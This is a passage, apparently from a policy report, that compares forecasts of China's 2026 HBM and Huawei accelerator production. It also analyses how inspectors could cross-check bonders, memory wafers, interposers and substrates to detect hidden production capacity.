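Published forecasts of China's HBM production in 2026 differ by more than a factor of four. The last column of the table uses the formula's central values for speed, utilisation and yield, and assumes eight-die stacks.

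| Forecast | Chinese HBM in 2026 | Accelerators | Bonders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | About 2 million stacks | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs | About 7 |
| AI Frontiers, February 2026 | About 7 million stacks | About 600,000 | About 26 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 1.6 million stacks, inferred from its assumptions | About 240,000 Ascend 950DTs | About 6 |

The forecasts by Patel and colleagues and by Epoch AI are similar partly by coincidence. Patel and colleagues count 910Cs, which use eight stacks of HBM each, while Epoch AI counts 950DTs, which use four, so Epoch AI gets almost as many accelerators from less memory. Epoch AI also counts only Huawei's share of the HBM, which it estimates at 75% of CXMT's output and all of the output of XMC, a smaller producer. If Huawei used those stacks in 910Cs, it could make only about 120,000. The two forecasts also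 aren't independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, where Patel and colleagues work.

Epoch AI's estimate is cautious mostly because of its assumptions about timing. It assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month at the end of the year, and that an accelerator is finished five months after its wafer is started. Accelerators finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers that CXMT started between about August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making much less HBM. Epoch AI says these two assumptions together cut its estimate by three quarters.

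A rough reconstruction gives nearly the same result. Suppose CXMT started 2,500 wafers a month in late 2025, then raised the monthly figure steadily from 5,000 in January to 30,000 in December. It would have started about 100,000 wafers in the relevant twelve months. At 500 dies a wafer and Wang and colleagues' yields, those wafers would make about 1.5 million stacks. Adding XMC's output and then counting only Huawei's share gives about 1.3 million stacks, enough for 260,000 950DTs if 80% of the packages work.

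If CXMT had instead started 30,000 wafers every month, the same yields would give 5.5 million stacks, much closer to AI Frontiers' figure. AI Frontiers published its forecast four months before Wang and colleagues published theirs, and it doesn't explain its assumptions about wafers or yields. It may have expected CXMT to expand earlier or to lose fewer dies.

The table lists AI Frontiers' 7 million "dies" as stacks because AI Frontiers' accelerator figure makes sense only if they are stacks. If they were single dies, its forecast would be the lowest of the three.

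Epoch AI's forecast looks the most useful because it allows for the expansion during the year and states its assumptions. But if HBM is not the scarcest component, the forecast is an upper limit. It also assumes that Huawei makes the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT, with eight-die stacks. The 144-gigabyte version probably needs twelve-die stacks, so the same number of stacked dies would supply only 160,000 accelerators, and fewer if the taller stacks had a lower yield.

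A count of bonders would do little to show which forecast is right, because the lowest and highest differ by about 20 machines and CXMT could easily own that many spares. Inspectors would learn more from the number of dies the machines had placed. All three forecasts leave out accelerators with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, as well as the 950PR, which apparently uses no HBM.

### What a few missing bonders could make

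With the central values, one bonder could stack the memory for about 22,000 accelerators a year if each needed eight twelve-die stacks, or for about 67,000 of the smaller 950DTs. Five hidden bonders could therefore stack enough memory for all 240,000 of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's forecast, even if a fifth of the packages failed.

Inspectors couldn't find those five machines by comparing a country's declared output with its total bonding capacity. If the register listed 60 bonders, uncertainty about their speed and utilisation would be nearly sixfold, while the five would add only about 8% to capacity, so the declared output would look normal with or without them. Inspectors would have to find the gap in the records by matching each serial number to a machine, which doesn't depend on how fast the machine works.

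A hidden bonder would still need memory dies. Keeping it supplied at CXMT's current yields would take about 1,500 HBM wafers a month, which is 0.4% of CXMT's expected total capacity but 5% of its expected HBM wafers. Inspectors who knew only how much DRAM CXMT made would almost certainly miss the diversion. They should notice it if they could count, to within 2%, the wafers that went through the tools that make vias. The owner could avoid that count by making the vias at another hidden plant, but would then have to hide those tools as well.

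### Checking one step against another

The scarcest component limits how many accelerators a country can make. Inspectors can therefore work out a ceiling for each step and use the lowest:

accelerators per year ≤ the smallest of the ceilings for logic dies, memory wafers with vias, bonding, interposers and substrates

Huawei's production shows that estimating output from a single production step can be misleading. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough logic dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 accelerators because it lacked enough HBM. For 2026, they estimated that there could be enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs, but enough domestic HBM for no more than 300,000. On those estimates, an inspector who looked only at logic would overestimate output by a factor of more than 16.

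The next table gives an invented example for an accelerator with four stacks of eight dies each. It shows how many packages the country could assemble in a year, based on each record.

| What inspectors find | What they assume | Packages it could support |
|---|---|---|
| 60 TC bonders | 300–1,000 bonds an hour, 50–85% utilisation, 70% stack yield | 1.7–9.8 million |
| 30,000 memory wafers with vias a month | 500 dies a wafer, 30–40% good before stacking, 65–75% stack yield | 1.1–1.7 million |
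| 5,000 interposer wafers a month | 20 interposers a wafer, 95–98% good | 1.14–1.18 million |
| 1 million substrates a year | An error of up to 5% in deliveries and stock | 0.95–1.05 million |

The bonders alone would allow as many as 9.8 million packages. The memory wafers lower the maximum to 1.7 million, the interposers to 1.18 million and the substrates to 1.05 million. With all four records, the inspector no longer needs to know how fast the bonders run, because even at the slowest assumed speed they could handle more memory than 1.05 million packages would need.

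This works only if the record for the scarcest component is complete. If a domestic company secretly made another 500,000 substrates, the ceiling of 1.05 million would be wrong. Inspectors who distrusted the substrate records could use the interposers instead, and then the memory wafers, but the answer would be less precise each time. They would also have to add any HBM the country imported or had in storage, or the memory ceiling would be too low.

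The records also have to cover matching periods. If CXMT increased its HBM wafers from 5,000 to 30,000 a month over a year, the accelerators it supplied in December would contain memory from wafers started in July, when it was starting about 20,000 a month. An inspector who compared those accelerators with December's wafers would think a third of the memory was missing, even though nobody had diverted any.

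Comparing the steps also shows where a hidden production line would be most visible. To assemble 100,000 packages a year in the same example, with CXMT's yields, the owner would need:

| Item | Amount needed | Share of the declared total |
|---|---|---|
| TC bonders | 2 | 3% |
| Memory wafers with vias | About 26,000 | 7% |
| Interposer wafers | About 5,000 | 8% |
| Substrates | 100,000 | 10% |

If the owner took all of these from declared plants, inspectors could detect the missing bonders by checking serial numbers, and the other missing items if their accounts were accurate to within a few per cent. If the owner made the items in secret, no declared stock would be missing, and inspectors would have to look for the hidden plants' equipment. Two bonders would be easy to hide, but the owner would also need via tools, a source of DRAM wafers and logic dies, and a substrate line. A supplier's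 record of any one of these could lead inspectors to the rest.
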